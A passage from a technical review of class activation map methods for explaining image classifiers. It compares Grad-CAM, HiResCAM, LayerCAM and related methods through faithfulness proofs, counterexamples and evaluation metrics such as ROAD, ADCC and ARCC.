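Draelos and Carin compared the methods on versions of two convolutional networks, ResNet-34 and DenseNet-121, that end in one fully connected layer without global average pooling. They trained the networks on 7,087 photographs and tested them on 1,449 others.

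They first measured the distance between each heatmap and the true contributions of the cells. For HiResCAM it was 0, as the proof guarantees. For Grad-CAM on ResNet-34, the mean distance ranged from 0.63 for sofas to 3.03 for airplanes. Ordinary training therefore produces weights that vary enough within a map to change the heatmap. But the distances have no natural scale, so it is hard to tell how misleading the altered heatmaps would be.

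Grad-CAM outlined objects slightly better than HiResCAM on average. Draelos and Carin turned the heatmaps into outlines, using the best cut-off for each method, class and network, and measured their overlap with outlines drawn by people. On ResNet-34, the average overlap was 31.8% for Grad-CAM and 29.1% for HiResCAM. On DenseNet-121, the averages were 29.4% and 28.9%. The better method varied by class. Grad-CAM led for people on ResNet-34, 29.4% to 23.5%, while HiResCAM led for birds on DenseNet-121, 31.4% to 25.4%.

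They also showed 42 crowd workers pairs of Grad-CAM and HiResCAM heatmaps for 250 combinations of image and class, without naming the methods, and collected five answers to each of three questions. Workers more often judged the Grad-CAM heatmap smoother or rounder in all 20 classes, bigger in 16, and more focused on the object in 18. For dogs, 71% of answers called the Grad-CAM heatmap bigger and 14% the HiResCAM one. For potted plants, the clearest exception, the figures were 22% and 68%.

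These results are the best argument for averaging. Averaging tends to produce a smooth area that covers more of the object, which is useful for weakly supervised segmentation, the task of outlining objects with a network trained only on image labels. But classifiers often rely on a small part of an object, such as a dog's head, and a faithful heatmap then covers only that part. A heatmap that covers the whole dog is more useful for outlining it but explains the classifier's decision less accurately.

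Draelos and Carin conclude that nobody should use overlap with an object to judge whether an explanation is correct. This follows, because locating an object and explaining a classification are different aims. Their claim that only a proof can establish faithfulness is too strong, since researchers can also test the methods on networks built to ignore a known part of the image. They also take HiResCAM's low overlap as a sign that their networks used the background. But overlap would also be low if a network used only part of the object, such as a dog's head, and it would be low for any heatmap on a coarse grid.

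Draelos and Carin compare HiResCAM and Grad-CAM on two examples from a network trained to find abnormalities in chest CT scans. Both abnormalities were in the lungs. HiResCAM highlighted the lungs, while Grad-CAM highlighted the heart and the body wall. A doctor checking whether the network had used the right organ would have reached opposite conclusions from the two methods.

### LayerCAM and the earlier layers

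The earlier layers of a network have finer grids. The third block of VGG-16, for example, has maps of 56 by 56 cells, compared with 14 by 14 in the last block. But Selvaraju and colleagues found that Grad-CAM locates objects poorly in these earlier layers, and Rebuffi and colleagues attribute this to averaging the gradients.

In 2021, Jiang, Zhang and colleagues, in *LayerCAM*, proposed a rule meant to work at these layers too. It weights each cell by its own gradient if the gradient is positive and by zero otherwise. *Reliable Visualization for Deep Speaker Recognition* (2022), which covers the method for networks that recognise voices, gives the formula as

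LayerCAM(i, j) = ReLU( Σₖ max(∂y/∂Aᵏ(i, j), 0) · Aᵏ(i, j) )

In the numerical example, LayerCAM gives [8, 0; 3, 0], the same as HiResCAM after the ReLU. The two methods differ when feature maps make contributions of opposite sign to a cell. If one map contributes 2 and another −6, HiResCAM gives the cell a value of −4 and leaves it blank. LayerCAM gives it a value of 2 and highlights it, even though the cell lowered the score on balance. LayerCAM therefore lacks HiResCAM's guarantee even for networks with one fully connected layer.

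Grad-CAM++ also discards negative gradients, but in LayerCAM a positive gradient affects only its own cell. For a second class with the opposite derivatives, Grad-CAM++ highlights three cells of the example, while LayerCAM gives [0, 0; 0, 3] and marks only the cell that supports that class.

In LayerCAM, Jiang and colleagues combine heatmaps from several layers, so that late layers supply rough location and earlier ones supply detail. This fits Rebuffi and colleagues' finding that combining layers helped gradient times activation but harmed Grad-CAM. Jiang and colleagues tested LayerCAM on locating and segmenting objects, which measures localization but not faithfulness.

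Averaging also smooths noisy gradients, and methods that drop it lose this smoothing. *Relevance-CAM* (2021) attributes the noise in gradient-based heatmaps at intermediate layers to shattered gradients, and takes its weights from layer-wise relevance propagation instead. *Rethinking Class Activation Maps for Segmentation* (2023) also treats noise as the main obstacle to using shallow layers, and truncates the gradients as one remedy.

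### Gradients along a path

*Integrated Grad-CAM* addresses saturation rather than averaging. It starts from a black image, brightens it to the original in m equal steps, makes a heatmap at each step and averages the results:

heatmap = (1/m) Σₜ ReLU( Σₖ gₜᵏ · (Aₜᵏ − A₀ᵏ) )

Here Aₜᵏ is feature map k at step t, A₀ᵏ is the same map for the black image, and gₜᵏ is the sum of the gradients over the map at step t. In the earlier example of the saturated score, if the activation a grows from 0 to 2 in proportion to the brightness, the gradient is 1 for the first half of the path and 0 for the second. With many steps the result is about 0.25, whereas Grad-CAM gives 0.

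Draelos and Carin's objection still applies because gₜᵏ is a single number for the whole map. If the layers below the target layer in the numerical example have no biases, the activations grow in proportion to the brightness while the gradients stay constant. Every step then produces a scaled copy of the same misleading heatmap, [0, 0; 0.5, 1.5].

The measured gains were small. With only the top 15% of pixels kept, the average drop on PASCAL VOC 2007 was 47.96% on VGG-16, compared with 49.47% for Grad-CAM, and 34.49% on ResNet-50, compared with 35.80%. The share of the heatmap on the object rose by half a percentage point or less. With 20 steps, the method took 54.8 milliseconds per image, compared with 11.3 for Grad-CAM.

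### The dummy axiom

Hamilton, Lundberg and colleagues proved in *Axiomatic Explanations for Visual Search, Retrieval, and Similarity Learning* (2021) that Grad-CAM can give credit to a cell that has no influence on the output. This violates the dummy axiom, under which a player who never changes the payoff must receive nothing. The axiom comes from the Shapley value, a rule in game theory for dividing a payoff among players.

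The proof multiplies all the activations in each cell by a number s(i, j), which is 0 if the cell is absent and 1 if it is intact. Integrated gradients would raise all these numbers together from 0 to 1 and average the derivatives along the way. Hamilton and colleagues approximate that average by the derivative at the end of the path, where every cell is intact. By the chain rule, it is

∂y/∂s(i, j) = Σₖ Aᵏ(i, j) · ∂y/∂Aᵏ(i, j)

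HiResCAM multiplies each activation in a feature map by its own derivative and sums the products across maps. Grad-CAM replaces each derivative with the average over its map, which is guaranteed to leave the result unchanged only if the derivatives are the same throughout each map. Otherwise, a cell with a derivative of zero can get a positive weight because the average includes the derivatives of other cells.

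If the last layer of the numerical example gave A2 = [0, 0; 1, 3] the weights [2, 2; 0, 2], the bottom left cell of A2 could never affect the score, because its weight would be 0. Grad-CAM's channel weight would be 6/4 = 1.5, and XGrad-CAM's would be (1 · 0 + 3 · 2)/4 = 1.5. Both methods would give that cell a value of 1.5, whereas HiResCAM would give it 0.

Hamilton and colleagues study models that score how similar two images are, as in visual search. For their counterexample, they multiplied the left half of one image's feature maps by zero before the comparison. Grad-CAM still highlighted parts of the left half.

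Their method applies integrated gradients to each cell of the feature maps, so it neither averages gradients nor relies on the gradient at a single point. On PASCAL VOC photographs, they blurred the 30% of pixels that each method ranked highest. With DenseNet-121, the similarity fell by 0.20 for their method and 0.12 for Grad-CAM. With VGG-11, it fell by 0.14 and 0.09. But these models average each feature map before comparing the images, so the gradient is the same at every cell of a map, and averaging it changes nothing. The improvement must therefore come from the integration path or its baseline, a blurred image, and isn't evidence against averaging gradients.

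### A network that can't see the bottom of the image

Taimeskhanov, Sicre and Garreau (2024), in *CAM-Based Methods Can See through Walls*, tested the objection on a network trained so that it could not use the bottom of the image. They removed the last max-pooling layer from a version of VGG-16, which left feature maps of 14 by 14 cells. They then held the first fully connected layer's weights for the bottom nine rows of cells at zero throughout training. As a result, the lowest 54 rows of pixels, 24% of the image, could not affect the score. The network still classified 66.5% of the ImageNet validation images correctly, compared with 71.5% for the same network without the zeroed weights.

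They built two sets of 100 test images, each with one animal in the visible part and another of the same kind in the blind part. They made one set by joining strips from two photographs and the other with an image generator. They then measured the length of the heatmap vector (the square root of the sum of its squared values) in the blind part as a percentage of its length over the whole image. A uniform heatmap would score 49%.

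| Method | Source of the weights | Joined photographs | Generated images |
|---|---|---|---|
| HiResCAM | Gradient of each cell | 0.0 | 0.0 |
| Score-CAM | Network's output for the image masked by each map | 19.9 | 18.5 |
| Ablation-CAM | Drop in score when a map is removed | 21.0 | 20.8 |
| Grad-CAM | Average gradient | 22.7 | 21.6 |
| XGrad-CAM | Gradient averaged in proportion to activation | 23.8 | 22.8 |
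| Grad-CAM++ | Weighted positive gradients | 28.8 | 28.5 |
| Opti-CAM | Optimisation of the score for the masked image | 32.7 | 32.0 |
| Eigen-CAM | Main pattern in the activations | 51.7 | 55.8 |

Score-CAM, Ablation-CAM, Opti-CAM and Eigen-CAM don't use gradients to weight the maps, yet they also highlighted the animal that couldn't affect the network's output. The fault therefore comes from giving a whole map one weight, whether or not that weight is computed from gradients. HiResCAM scores exactly 0 because the gradient is zero in every masked cell. Taimeskhanov and colleagues left LayerCAM to future work, but it would score 0 for the same reason.

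They also prove a theorem about a small random network with one convolutional layer and one fully connected layer that ignores the lower half of its feature maps. With more than 20 filters, the expected Grad-CAM value is positive wherever the image isn't black, including in the ignored half. The expectation is positive because the final ReLU sets negative values to zero. The random weights are as likely to be negative as positive, so the value at any one place before the ReLU is too, and that place would be blank in about half of such networks. The trained network gives much stronger evidence than the theorem, although few real classifiers have weights that vary so abruptly with position.

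HiResCAM's heatmap is also misleading on this network. It is blank over the lowest 61% of the image, although only the lowest 24% has no effect on the output. The fifth row of cells, the lowest that the network uses, lies over pixel rows 65 to 80 but depends on pixels as far down as row 170. HiResCAM correctly shows that the cells below the fifth row play no part, but upsampling makes the pixels beneath them appear unused too.

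### The pixels behind a late cell

Zhang and Günther (2026), in *FAME*, examined this upsampling assumption in ordinary networks. They looked for the pixels that most affect a cell within its receptive field, the area of pixels that can affect it. Their method changes the image in small steps to push all the activations in one cell towards zero. The pixels that change most have the greatest influence on the cell.

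The last feature maps of ResNet-101 have 7 by 7 cells, each covering a square of 32 by 32 pixels in the image. For a photograph of a bear, some cells depended mainly on a small part of the animal, such as its head or an ear, while others depended on a large area that included much of the body and the background. In face-recognition networks, the area grew and shifted with depth. In a 34-layer network, each cell in the top row depended on a fairly fixed area of its own, but with 50 and 101 layers these cells took much of their information from the centre of the face.

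A heatmap can therefore have the right value for every cell and still highlight the wrong part of the photograph. If a cell in the top row contributes strongly because of the nose lower in the photograph, upsampling colours the top of the image. HiResCAM's guarantee does not prevent this error, because it applies only to the feature maps.

Zhang and Günther conclude that CAM-based methods are unreliable. Their example pictures show that the assumption can fail, but they give no measurements over many images. Their method also finds the pixels that would most easily change a cell, which needn't be the ones that activated it. Grad-CAM's accuracy of about 90% in the pointing game with ResNet-50 suggests that the displacement is usually too small for Grad-CAM to miss the object altogether. The displacement matters more when someone wants to know which part of a face or an organ the network used.

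### Networks with and without pooling

In networks with global average pooling, averaging the gradients makes no difference at the last layer. In Zhang and Günther's tests on 5,000 ImageNet photographs, Grad-CAM and HiResCAM heatmaps both had an overlap of 38.76% with the objects' bounding boxes, and the two methods had almost identical results when pixels were removed.

The face-recognition networks flatten the feature maps into a list instead of pooling them this way, so the weights depend on position, as in the numerical example. On these networks, Zhang and Günther compared Grad-CAM with an element-wise version that multiplies each activation by its own gradient. They removed pixels from one of two photographs in steps, highest-ranked first, and measured how accurately the network could still tell whether both showed the same person. They also ran the test in reverse, adding the highest-ranked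 pixels first. The table gives the average accuracy over all steps for the 101-layer network. A good heatmap gives low accuracy for removal and high accuracy for insertion.

| Photographs | Removal, Grad-CAM | Removal, element-wise | Insertion, Grad-CAM | Insertion, element-wise |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Faces with sunglasses | 72.62% | 60.44% | 77.89% | 90.09% |
| Faces with scarves | 69.48% | 59.12% | 80.50% | 90.80% |
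| Frontal and profile views | 74.91% | 59.26% | 85.21% | 94.36% |

The element-wise version did better on both measures for all three networks and all eight sets of photographs. Unlike the overlap scores on PASCAL VOC, this test measures what the network used, and it covers networks built for practical use rather than to expose a flaw. But some of the gain may have another cause. On ImageNet, the element-wise version had an overlap of 40.15%, compared with 38.76% for HiResCAM, so it must differ from Grad-CAM in more than the averaging.

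## How the methods compare in independent tests, 2020 to 2026

The Grad-CAM++ and XGrad-CAM papers each reported an improvement on Grad-CAM. Other researchers have since ranked the three methods differently. Much of the disagreement arises because each measure scores a different property of a heatmap.

### Insertion and deletion curves

The deletion test removes an image's pixels step by step, starting with those the heatmap ranks highest, and records the network's probability for the class after each step. The insertion test starts from a blank or blurred image and restores the pixels in the same order. The score for each test is the area under the probability curve. A good heatmap scores low on deletion, because the probability falls early, and high on insertion.

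In the numerical example, each of the four cells can serve as an image patch, and removing a patch sets its activations to zero in both feature maps. The true contributions are [8, 0; 3, −3], so the best order is top left, bottom left, top right, bottom right. Removing the cells in that order takes the class score from 8 to 0, −3, −3 and 0. With straight lines between these points, the average height of the curve is −0.5. Restoring the cells in the same order gives scores of 0, 8, 11, 11 and 8, with an average height of 8.5. The table ranks cells with equal values from left to right, top row first.

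| Cells ranked by | Deletion (lower is better) | Insertion (higher is better) |
|---|---|---|
| True contributions | −0.5 | 8.5 |
| XGrad-CAM | 0.25 | 7.75 |
| Grad-CAM++ | 4.5 | 3.5 |
| Grad-CAM | 5.75 | 2.25 |

The two numbers in every row add up to the class score, 8, because this network's score is the sum of the cells' contributions. Insertion therefore adds no information beyond deletion. The measures can disagree only if parts of the image interact. For example, if the network needs only one of a dog's ears, deletion has little effect until both are gone, while insertion raises the score as soon as the first is added.

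Both measures depend only on how a heatmap ranks the pixels. A heatmap that is red almost everywhere gets the same score as one with a single sharp peak if the two rank the pixels identically. Both measures also feed the network damaged images unlike anything in its training data.

### ROAD and the shape of the hole

An earlier test called ROAR (Remove And Retrain) deals with the damage by training a new classifier on images with the heatmap's highest-ranked pixels removed. If those pixels were important, the new classifier should do badly. Rong, Leemann and colleagues (2022), in *A Consistent and Efficient Evaluation Strategy for Attribution Methods*, showed that the new classifier can still classify images using the shape of the removed area.

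ROAR can give a perfect heatmap the worst possible score. For example, if the task is to tell whether an object is on the left or right of an image, a good heatmap marks the object and the test blacks it out. The retrained classifier can still get every answer right by using the position of the blacked-out area.

Rong and colleagues describe the problem with mutual information, which measures in bits how much one thing reveals about another. Let C be the class, M the mask of removed pixels and x′ the image after the gaps are filled. Then

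I(x′; C) = I(C; x′ | M) + I(C; M) − I(C; M | x′)

The left side limits how accurate the new classifier can be. The first term on the right is the class information in the remaining pixels, which is what the test should measure. The second is the information in the mask, and the third corrects for it. In the left-or-right task, the remaining pixels contain 0 bits and the mask contains 1 bit. With black filling, the mask is fully visible in the image, so the correction is 0 and the total is 0 + 1 − 0 = 1 bit. If the filling hid the mask perfectly, the correction would be 1 bit and the total would be 0, the correct value for the remaining pixels.

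ROAD (Remove And Debias) therefore fills the gaps with a noisy blend of the surrounding pixels, which makes the mask harder to detect. Rong and colleagues found that they could then skip the retraining without significantly changing the results, which reduces computation by up to 99%. Rankings also depended less on whether the test removed the most or the least relevant pixels first.

A common single ROAD score is the confidence left after removing the least relevant pixels minus the confidence left after removing the same share of the most relevant pixels, averaged over several shares. In the numerical example, removing the one, two or three least relevant cells under the true ranking leaves class scores of 11, 11 and 8. Removing the most relevant cells leaves 0, −3 and −3. The differences are 11, 14 and 11, so the mean is 12. The same calculation gives 10 for XGrad-CAM, −1.3 for Grad-CAM++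 and −4.7 for Grad-CAM. The example sets activations to zero, so it illustrates how ROAD computes the score but not how it fills in removed pixels.

ROAD is still biased toward smooth heatmaps, which matters when comparing pixel gradients with Grad-CAM. In *On Pitfalls of RemOve-And-Retrain*, Song, Cha and Seo (2023) smoothed heatmaps with a Gaussian blur, which uses neither the network nor the photograph and so can't add information about the network. Across 81 comparisons, covering three datasets, nine kinds of map and three shares of removed pixels, the blur improved the ROAD result in 78 and the ROAR result in 76.

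A test with random masks suggests why. Song and colleagues removed half of the pixels from photographs of 200 bird species and retrained the classifier. Its accuracy was 71% when the missing pixels were scattered at random and 28% when they formed one random rectangle. Neither mask came from an explanation method, but the rectangle can hide a whole bird, while scattered gaps leave its outline visible.

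Grad-CAM's smooth blobs could therefore do better in these tests than the specks of a pixel-gradient map because of their shape alone. Blurring had no consistent effect on Grad-CAM's ROAR scores, perhaps because its heatmaps are already smooth. The bias from shape matters less when comparing Grad-CAM with Grad-CAM++ and XGrad-CAM, since all three use the same coarse grid.

### A map that explains nothing

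Average drop has a simpler weakness, because the network loses no confidence if the heatmap hides nothing. In *Revisiting The Evaluation of Class Activation Mapping for Explainability*, Poppi, Cornia and colleagues (2021) deliberately built such a heatmap, called Fake-CAM. For every image and class, it is 1 everywhere except in the top left corner, where it is 0.

On the 50,000 validation photographs of ImageNet, Fake-CAM had an average drop of 0.15% with VGG-16, compared with 66.42% for Grad-CAM. It also raised the network's confidence for 45.51% of the photographs, more than any real method. Changing one corner of a photograph shifts the confidence very slightly, and almost half the time it shifts upward.

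Poppi and colleagues combined average drop with two other measures to penalise such maps. Complexity is in effect the mean value of the heatmap after rescaling to between 0 and 1. In the numerical example it is 0.25 for XGrad-CAM, 0.33 for Grad-CAM and 0.51 for Grad-CAM++. Coherency compares the heatmap with a second one, which the same method makes from the photograph multiplied by the first. *CAMs as Shapley Value-based Explainers* (2025) gives its formula as

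coherency = ½ · (correlation of the two heatmaps) + ½

Two unrelated heatmaps therefore still have a coherency of 50%. The combined measure, ADCC, is the harmonic mean of the three parts:

ADCC = 3 / (1/coherency + 1/(1 − complexity) + 1/(1 − average drop))

For Grad-CAM on VGG-16, the harmonic mean is 3/(1/0.692 + 1/0.844 + 1/0.336) = 0.535. A harmonic mean is close to zero if any of its parts is, so Fake-CAM scores close to zero because its complexity is almost 1, which makes 1 − complexity almost 0.

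The table gives the results for VGG-16, in per cent. Score-CAM serves as a comparison without gradients.

| Method | Average drop | Deletion | Insertion | Coherency | Complexity | ADCC |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fake-CAM | 0.15 | 32.87 | 35.70 | 100.00 | 100.00 | 0.01 |
| XGrad-CAM | 73.84 | 11.59 | 14.95 | 66.69 | 13.68 | 46.29 |
| Grad-CAM | 66.42 | 11.12 | 19.56 | 69.20 | 15.65 | 53.52 |
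| Grad-CAM++ | 32.88 | 8.82 | 36.60 | 89.34 | 26.33 | 75.65 |
| Score-CAM | 26.13 | 9.52 | 47.00 | 93.83 | 20.27 | 81.66 |

XGrad-CAM does worse than Grad-CAM on every metric except complexity, which contradicts what Fu and colleagues found on the same network. Grad-CAM++ does much better than both. Its average drop is 33.5 points lower than Grad-CAM's, whereas the Grad-CAM++ paper reported a difference of 9.7 points.

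The insertion scores are a reason to be careful with these numbers. On VGG-16, Fake-CAM scores well above Grad-CAM and XGrad-CAM on insertion, even though all but one of its values are equal and its order is therefore arbitrary. Grad-CAM beats Fake-CAM only on deletion there, but it beats Fake-CAM on insertion on the other five networks that Poppi and colleagues tested. Scattered heatmaps could produce this pattern, because removing scattered pieces of an object damages it quickly, but restoring them doesn't make it recognizable again.

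One possible cause is where the software reads the feature maps. Poppi and colleagues used the "last convolutional layer", which might mean its output before or after the ReLU. Before the ReLU, activations can be negative, and a negative activation times a negative channel weight counts as support for the class. The effect would be larger for XGrad-CAM, because it divides by the sum of each map's activations, which can then be close to zero. If a map's only nonzero activations are 4 and −3.9, with gradients of 1 and −1, its channel weight is (4 + 3.9)/0.1 = 79, although no gradient is larger than 1. It is uncertain whether this happened, but it would explain why XGrad-CAM did so poorly.

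### A ranking that depends on the mean

The order of Grad-CAM and Grad-CAM++ under ADCC changes with the network. ResNeXt is a residual network that splits its convolutions into parallel groups.

| Network | Grad-CAM | Grad-CAM++ | Score-CAM |
|---|---|---|---|
| VGG-16 | 53.52 | 75.65 | 81.66 |
| ResNet-18 | 69.98 | 74.24 | 77.30 |
| ResNet-50 | 75.27 | 75.86 | 78.14 |
| ResNet-101 | 76.40 | 76.34 | 78.55 |
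| ResNeXt-50 | 76.09 | 73.16 | 75.38 |
| ResNeXt-101 | 77.62 | 74.61 | 75.60 |

Because the five residual networks all end in global average pooling, XGrad-CAM is the same as Grad-CAM at their last layer, so Poppi and colleagues left XGrad-CAM out. Grad-CAM++ can differ there mainly because it drops negative channel weights. This had a large effect. On ResNet-50, complexity rose from 22% with Grad-CAM to 44% with Grad-CAM++, and average drop fell from 33% to 13%. The Grad-CAM++ paper had found a difference in average drop of only 1.5 points on that network.

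Grad-CAM++ shows about twice as much of the photograph as Grad-CAM, and the classifier loses less confidence. Which heatmap is better depends on how complexity is weighed against average drop, and ADCC weighs them by taking a harmonic mean. On ResNeXt-50, the three parts of the score are 82.72, 74.43 and 71.94 for Grad-CAM, and 97.30, 51.34 and 88.88 for Grad-CAM++. Their harmonic mean puts Grad-CAM ahead by 2.9 points, but an ordinary average would put Grad-CAM++ ahead, 79.2 to 76.4. An ordinary average would also reverse the order on ResNeXt-101.

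ADCC thus rules out one obvious cheat but doesn't show which of two real methods is more faithful. It is still used, for example as one of three main measures in *CAMs as Shapley Value-based Explainers*, which cautions that such measures may not fully capture how well a heatmap explains a model.

### Equal thresholds for locating objects

Localization tests have a similar problem, because the best threshold for drawing a box differs between methods. Choe, Oh and colleagues (2020), in *Evaluating Weakly Supervised Object Localization Methods Right*, examined five methods that had been reported to locate objects better than plain CAM. These methods compute heatmaps as CAM does but change how the network is trained, for example by hiding parts of the images so that the network learns to use more of each object. The published share of images with both the right class and an accurate box had risen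 from 43.6% for CAM to 48.7% on ImageNet, and from 49.4% to 62.3% on the bird photographs.

Choe and colleagues suspected that much of this progress came from tuning. Image labels don't show where objects end, so developers who train a network only on labels still need some boxes or outlines to choose thresholds and other settings. Some developers had tuned their methods on the test images.

To make the comparison fair, Choe and colleagues gave every method the same set of images with known object positions, 10 per class for ImageNet and 5 per class for two other datasets. They tried 30 random settings for each combination of method, network and dataset, which took about 9,000 hours of graphics card time in total. They then scored each method at its own best threshold, whether or not the network had classified the image correctly.

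| Method | ImageNet | Birds | OpenImages | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CAM | 63.5 | 68.8 | 59.1 | 63.8 |
| Best later method on average (Hide-and-Seek) | 63.4 | 70.7 | 57.8 | 64.0 |
| Fixed blob at the centre of the image | 52.5 | 59.7 | 45.8 | 52.3 |
| Network trained on the tuning images | 66.3 | 92.0 | 68.7 | 75.7 |

The gain from four years of published improvements shrank to 0.2 points. In an extended version with a revised measure, *Evaluation for Weakly Supervised Object Localization* (2020), all five methods scored 0.5 to 3.7 points below CAM on average. A network trained directly on the few tuning images did better than any of them.

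None of the five is Grad-CAM, Grad-CAM++ or XGrad-CAM, but the lesson about thresholds applies to them too. In the Grad-CAM++ paper, Grad-CAM++ leads Grad-CAM in overlap with the objects' boxes by 0.12 at a threshold of 0.5, but by only 0.05 when each method uses the best of its three thresholds. More than half of the lead at 0.5 therefore comes from using a threshold that suits Grad-CAM++ better.

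Better tuning can't fix every localization error. Choe and colleagues prove that if some of the background indicates the class more strongly than some part of the object does, no threshold can separate the object from the background, even if the heatmap shows exactly how strongly each part of the image indicates the class. For example, water is a better sign of a duck than the duck's feet, which are seldom visible, so a threshold low enough to include the feet will also include the water.

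### Blurred pixel gradients against CAM

The extended version also directly compares pixel gradients with a late layer. The test blurred the pixel maps heavily to remove their specks and used the same trained networks for all methods. The scores are average precision, in per cent, for the object's pixels in OpenImages photographs.

| Method | VGG-16 with pooling | Inception v3 | ResNet-50 |
|---|---|---|---|
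| Pixel gradients | 55.6 | 55.1 | 53.7 |
| Guided backpropagation | 55.2 | 54.6 | 52.7 |
| SmoothGrad | 49.1 | 48.3 | 39.6 |
| Integrated gradients | 58.6 | 57.3 | 56.7 |
| CAM | 59.2 | 63.6 | 58.7 |

All three networks end in global average pooling, so Grad-CAM and XGrad-CAM would give the same heatmaps as CAM apart from the final ReLU. CAM beats blurred pixel gradients by 3.6 to 8.5 points, so noise alone doesn't explain why pixel gradients locate objects less well. But integrated gradients, which also work at the pixels, come within 0.6 points of CAM on VGG-16 and 2.0 on ResNet-50. They average gradients over a path and multiply by the input, and their results suggest that part of CAM's advantage over a plain gradient has little to do with the choice of layer.

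SmoothGrad did worse than plain pixel gradients on every network, even though its inventors had judged its maps visually more coherent. The results cover localization but not faithfulness.

### Tests with a known answer

Domeniconi, Stramiglio and colleagues (2026), in *How to Evaluate and Refine your CAM*, evaluated the measures themselves. They began with HalfCAM, a trivial map that scores well on ADCC. It gives every pixel a value of 0.5, except for one pixel at 0 and another at 1, which prevent rescaling from changing the rest. The network then receives the whole photograph at half brightness and usually still recognises it.

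HalfCAM is the same for every photograph, so its coherency is perfect, and its complexity is 0.5. If the dimming lowers the network's confidence by 10%, ADCC is 3/(1 + 1/0.5 + 1/0.9) = 0.73. That is higher than the 0.535 for Grad-CAM on VGG-16 and close to the 0.757 for Grad-CAM++. Domeniconi and colleagues tested HalfCAM on 1,000 ImageNet photographs with four networks and found that its average drop and ADCC scores were comparable to those of real methods. Its ROAD score was low because a flat map doesn't rank the pixels in any useful order.

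Their own measure, ARCC, replaces the average-drop part of ADCC with ROAD:

ARCC = 3 / (1/coherency + 1/(1 − complexity) + 1/ROAD)

With a ROAD score of 0.02, HalfCAM would get 3/(1 + 2 + 50) = 0.06.

To find out which measure to trust, the researchers needed images whose correct explanation they already knew. They placed circles, squares and triangles, filled or empty, on crowded backgrounds from the *Where's Waldo?* picture books. The shapes varied in colour, size, angle and position, and all six classes had the same mixture of backgrounds, so the background gave no clue to the class. The networks reached about 99% accuracy, which they could do only by using the shapes.

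Domeniconi and colleagues then made heatmaps with ten methods and compared each heatmap with the true position of the shape. A good measure should give high scores to the heatmaps that match the shapes. ARCC scores had the highest correlation with how well the heatmaps matched, and average drop scores had the lowest. On FunnyBirds, a second set of artificial images in which researchers can remove individual parts of a bird and observe the effect, ARCC and ROAD did about equally well and average drop again came last.

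This is strong evidence against relying on average drop, the measure behind much of the case for Grad-CAM++. The support for ARCC is weaker. A network can tell a triangle from a square by its corners, so a faithful heatmap might mark only the corners and match the full shape poorly. Also, ROAD depends only on the order of a heatmap's pixels, while complexity depends on their values, so anyone can raise ARCC by making a heatmap more peaked without changing that order. With a coherency of 0.9 and a ROAD score of 0.5, lowering complexity from 0.4 to 0.1 raises ARCC from 0.63 to 0.71.

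### Grad-CAM++ at an early layer

Domeniconi and colleagues also used ARCC to compare heatmaps on ImageNet photographs. The networks included Swin-Tiny, a transformer, and ConvNeXt-Tiny, a newer convolutional network. They applied the CAM methods at the end of each network's shallowest stage, where the grid is fine. They tested Grad-CAM++ but not Grad-CAM or XGrad-CAM.

| Method | VGG-11 | ResNet-18 | Swin-Tiny | ConvNeXt-Tiny |
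|---|---|---|---|---|
| Grad-CAM++ | 0.22 | 0.37 | 0.15 | 0.47 |
| LayerCAM | 0.28 | 0.52 | 0.30 | 0.58 |
| Score-CAM | 0.24 | 0.37 | 0.41 | 0.34 |
| ShapleyCAM | 0.44 | 0.42 | 0.28 | 0.42 |
| Guided Grad-CAM | 0.42 | 0.51 | 0.28 | 0.39 |
| Pixel gradient times input | 0.33 | 0.23 | 0.14 | 0.14 |
| Grad-CAM++ with RefineCAM | 0.27 | 0.51 | 0.07 | 0.65 |

LayerCAM does better than Grad-CAM++ on all four networks, which is consistent with the objection to using one weight per feature map at early layers. On VGG-11, Grad-CAM++ also does worse than pixel gradient times input, so moving from the pixels to an internal layer doesn't help if the layer is too shallow for the weighting rule.

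Guided Grad-CAM scores well on ARCC, although it failed the randomisation tests. Its maps are mostly thin outlines, which keeps complexity low, so its high scores may be another sign that ARCC favours sparse maps.

The paper's second proposal, RefineCAM, makes a heatmap at the early layer and at every later stage, enlarges them all to the size of the image and multiplies them together. A pixel keeps a high value only if it has one at every stage, so the late layers remove noise and the early one supplies detail. A RefineCAM version had the highest score of all the combinations tested on three of the four networks. On the fourth, VGG-11, DeepLift scored highest, at 0.54. DeepLift compares the network's activations with those for a reference image.

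Multiplying numbers between 0 and 1 makes most of them smaller, so RefineCAM tends to lower complexity, which raises the ARCC score. The improvement for Grad-CAM++ on ResNet-18, from 0.37 to 0.51, may therefore come partly from lower heatmap values. But RefineCAM made Grad-CAM++ worse on Swin-Tiny.

### Missing standards

Eshghi and colleagues call evaluation in this field fragmented. Papers use different target layers, image sizes, thresholds and ways of removing pixels, so their numbers are seldom comparable. In one comparison that used a single procedure on VGG-16, newer methods weren't always better on both insertion and deletion. In another on ImageNet, Score-CAM and Ablation-CAM placed more of their heatmaps inside the objects' bounding boxes than Grad-CAM and Grad-CAM++.

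They propose that every paper report the network and layer, the exact quantity explained, the rescaling and thresholds, the number of forward and backward passes, any outside help such as a segmentation model, and the measures computed. This would help in interpreting the puzzling VGG-16 results, because a precise description of the layer would show whether XGrad-CAM used activations from before or after the ReLU.

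### Heatmaps for users and doctors

Good scores on these measures don't guarantee that a heatmap helps anyone. Eshghi and colleagues cite studies of Grad-CAM and Debiased-CAM as evidence that heatmaps can help people judge how far to trust a model or perform a task. These studies offer only limited support for the plain heatmap. Participants in the Grad-CAM study saw Guided Grad-CAM instead. Debiased-CAM trains a network to produce better heatmaps for blurred or discoloured photographs, so its benefits may not extend to a method applied to an ordinary network. A stricter test would measure whether people who see the heatmaps can better predict what the network will do with a new image.

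People also judge heatmaps unreliably when they already know where the evidence should be. Domeniconi and colleagues imagine a network trained on X-rays in which every image with a tumour also has a small cross at the bottom. The network learns to look for the cross, and a faithful heatmap marks it. A doctor would probably call that heatmap bad because it doesn't mark the tumour, even though it reveals a dangerous flaw in the network.

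Several known weaknesses are more serious in medical images. Organs appear together in nearly every scan, so a network can easily rely on the wrong one. Eshghi and colleagues note that this makes ordinary CAM heatmaps unreliable guides to an organ's outline. Heatmaps can also be too coarse. A dermatologist may need to know whether the network used a mole's irregular border, but a heatmap from a coarse grid can mark only the whole mole.

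### Where the rankings reverse

On VGG-16, Grad-CAM++ beats Grad-CAM when each method can reveal as much of the photograph as its heatmap covers. Grad-CAM does better in Desai and Ramaswamy's test, where every method keeps the same share of pixels, and in Taimeskhanov and colleagues' test, which measures how much of the heatmap falls on an area the network can't use. The advantage of Grad-CAM++ in independent tests therefore comes mostly from its heatmaps covering more of the image.

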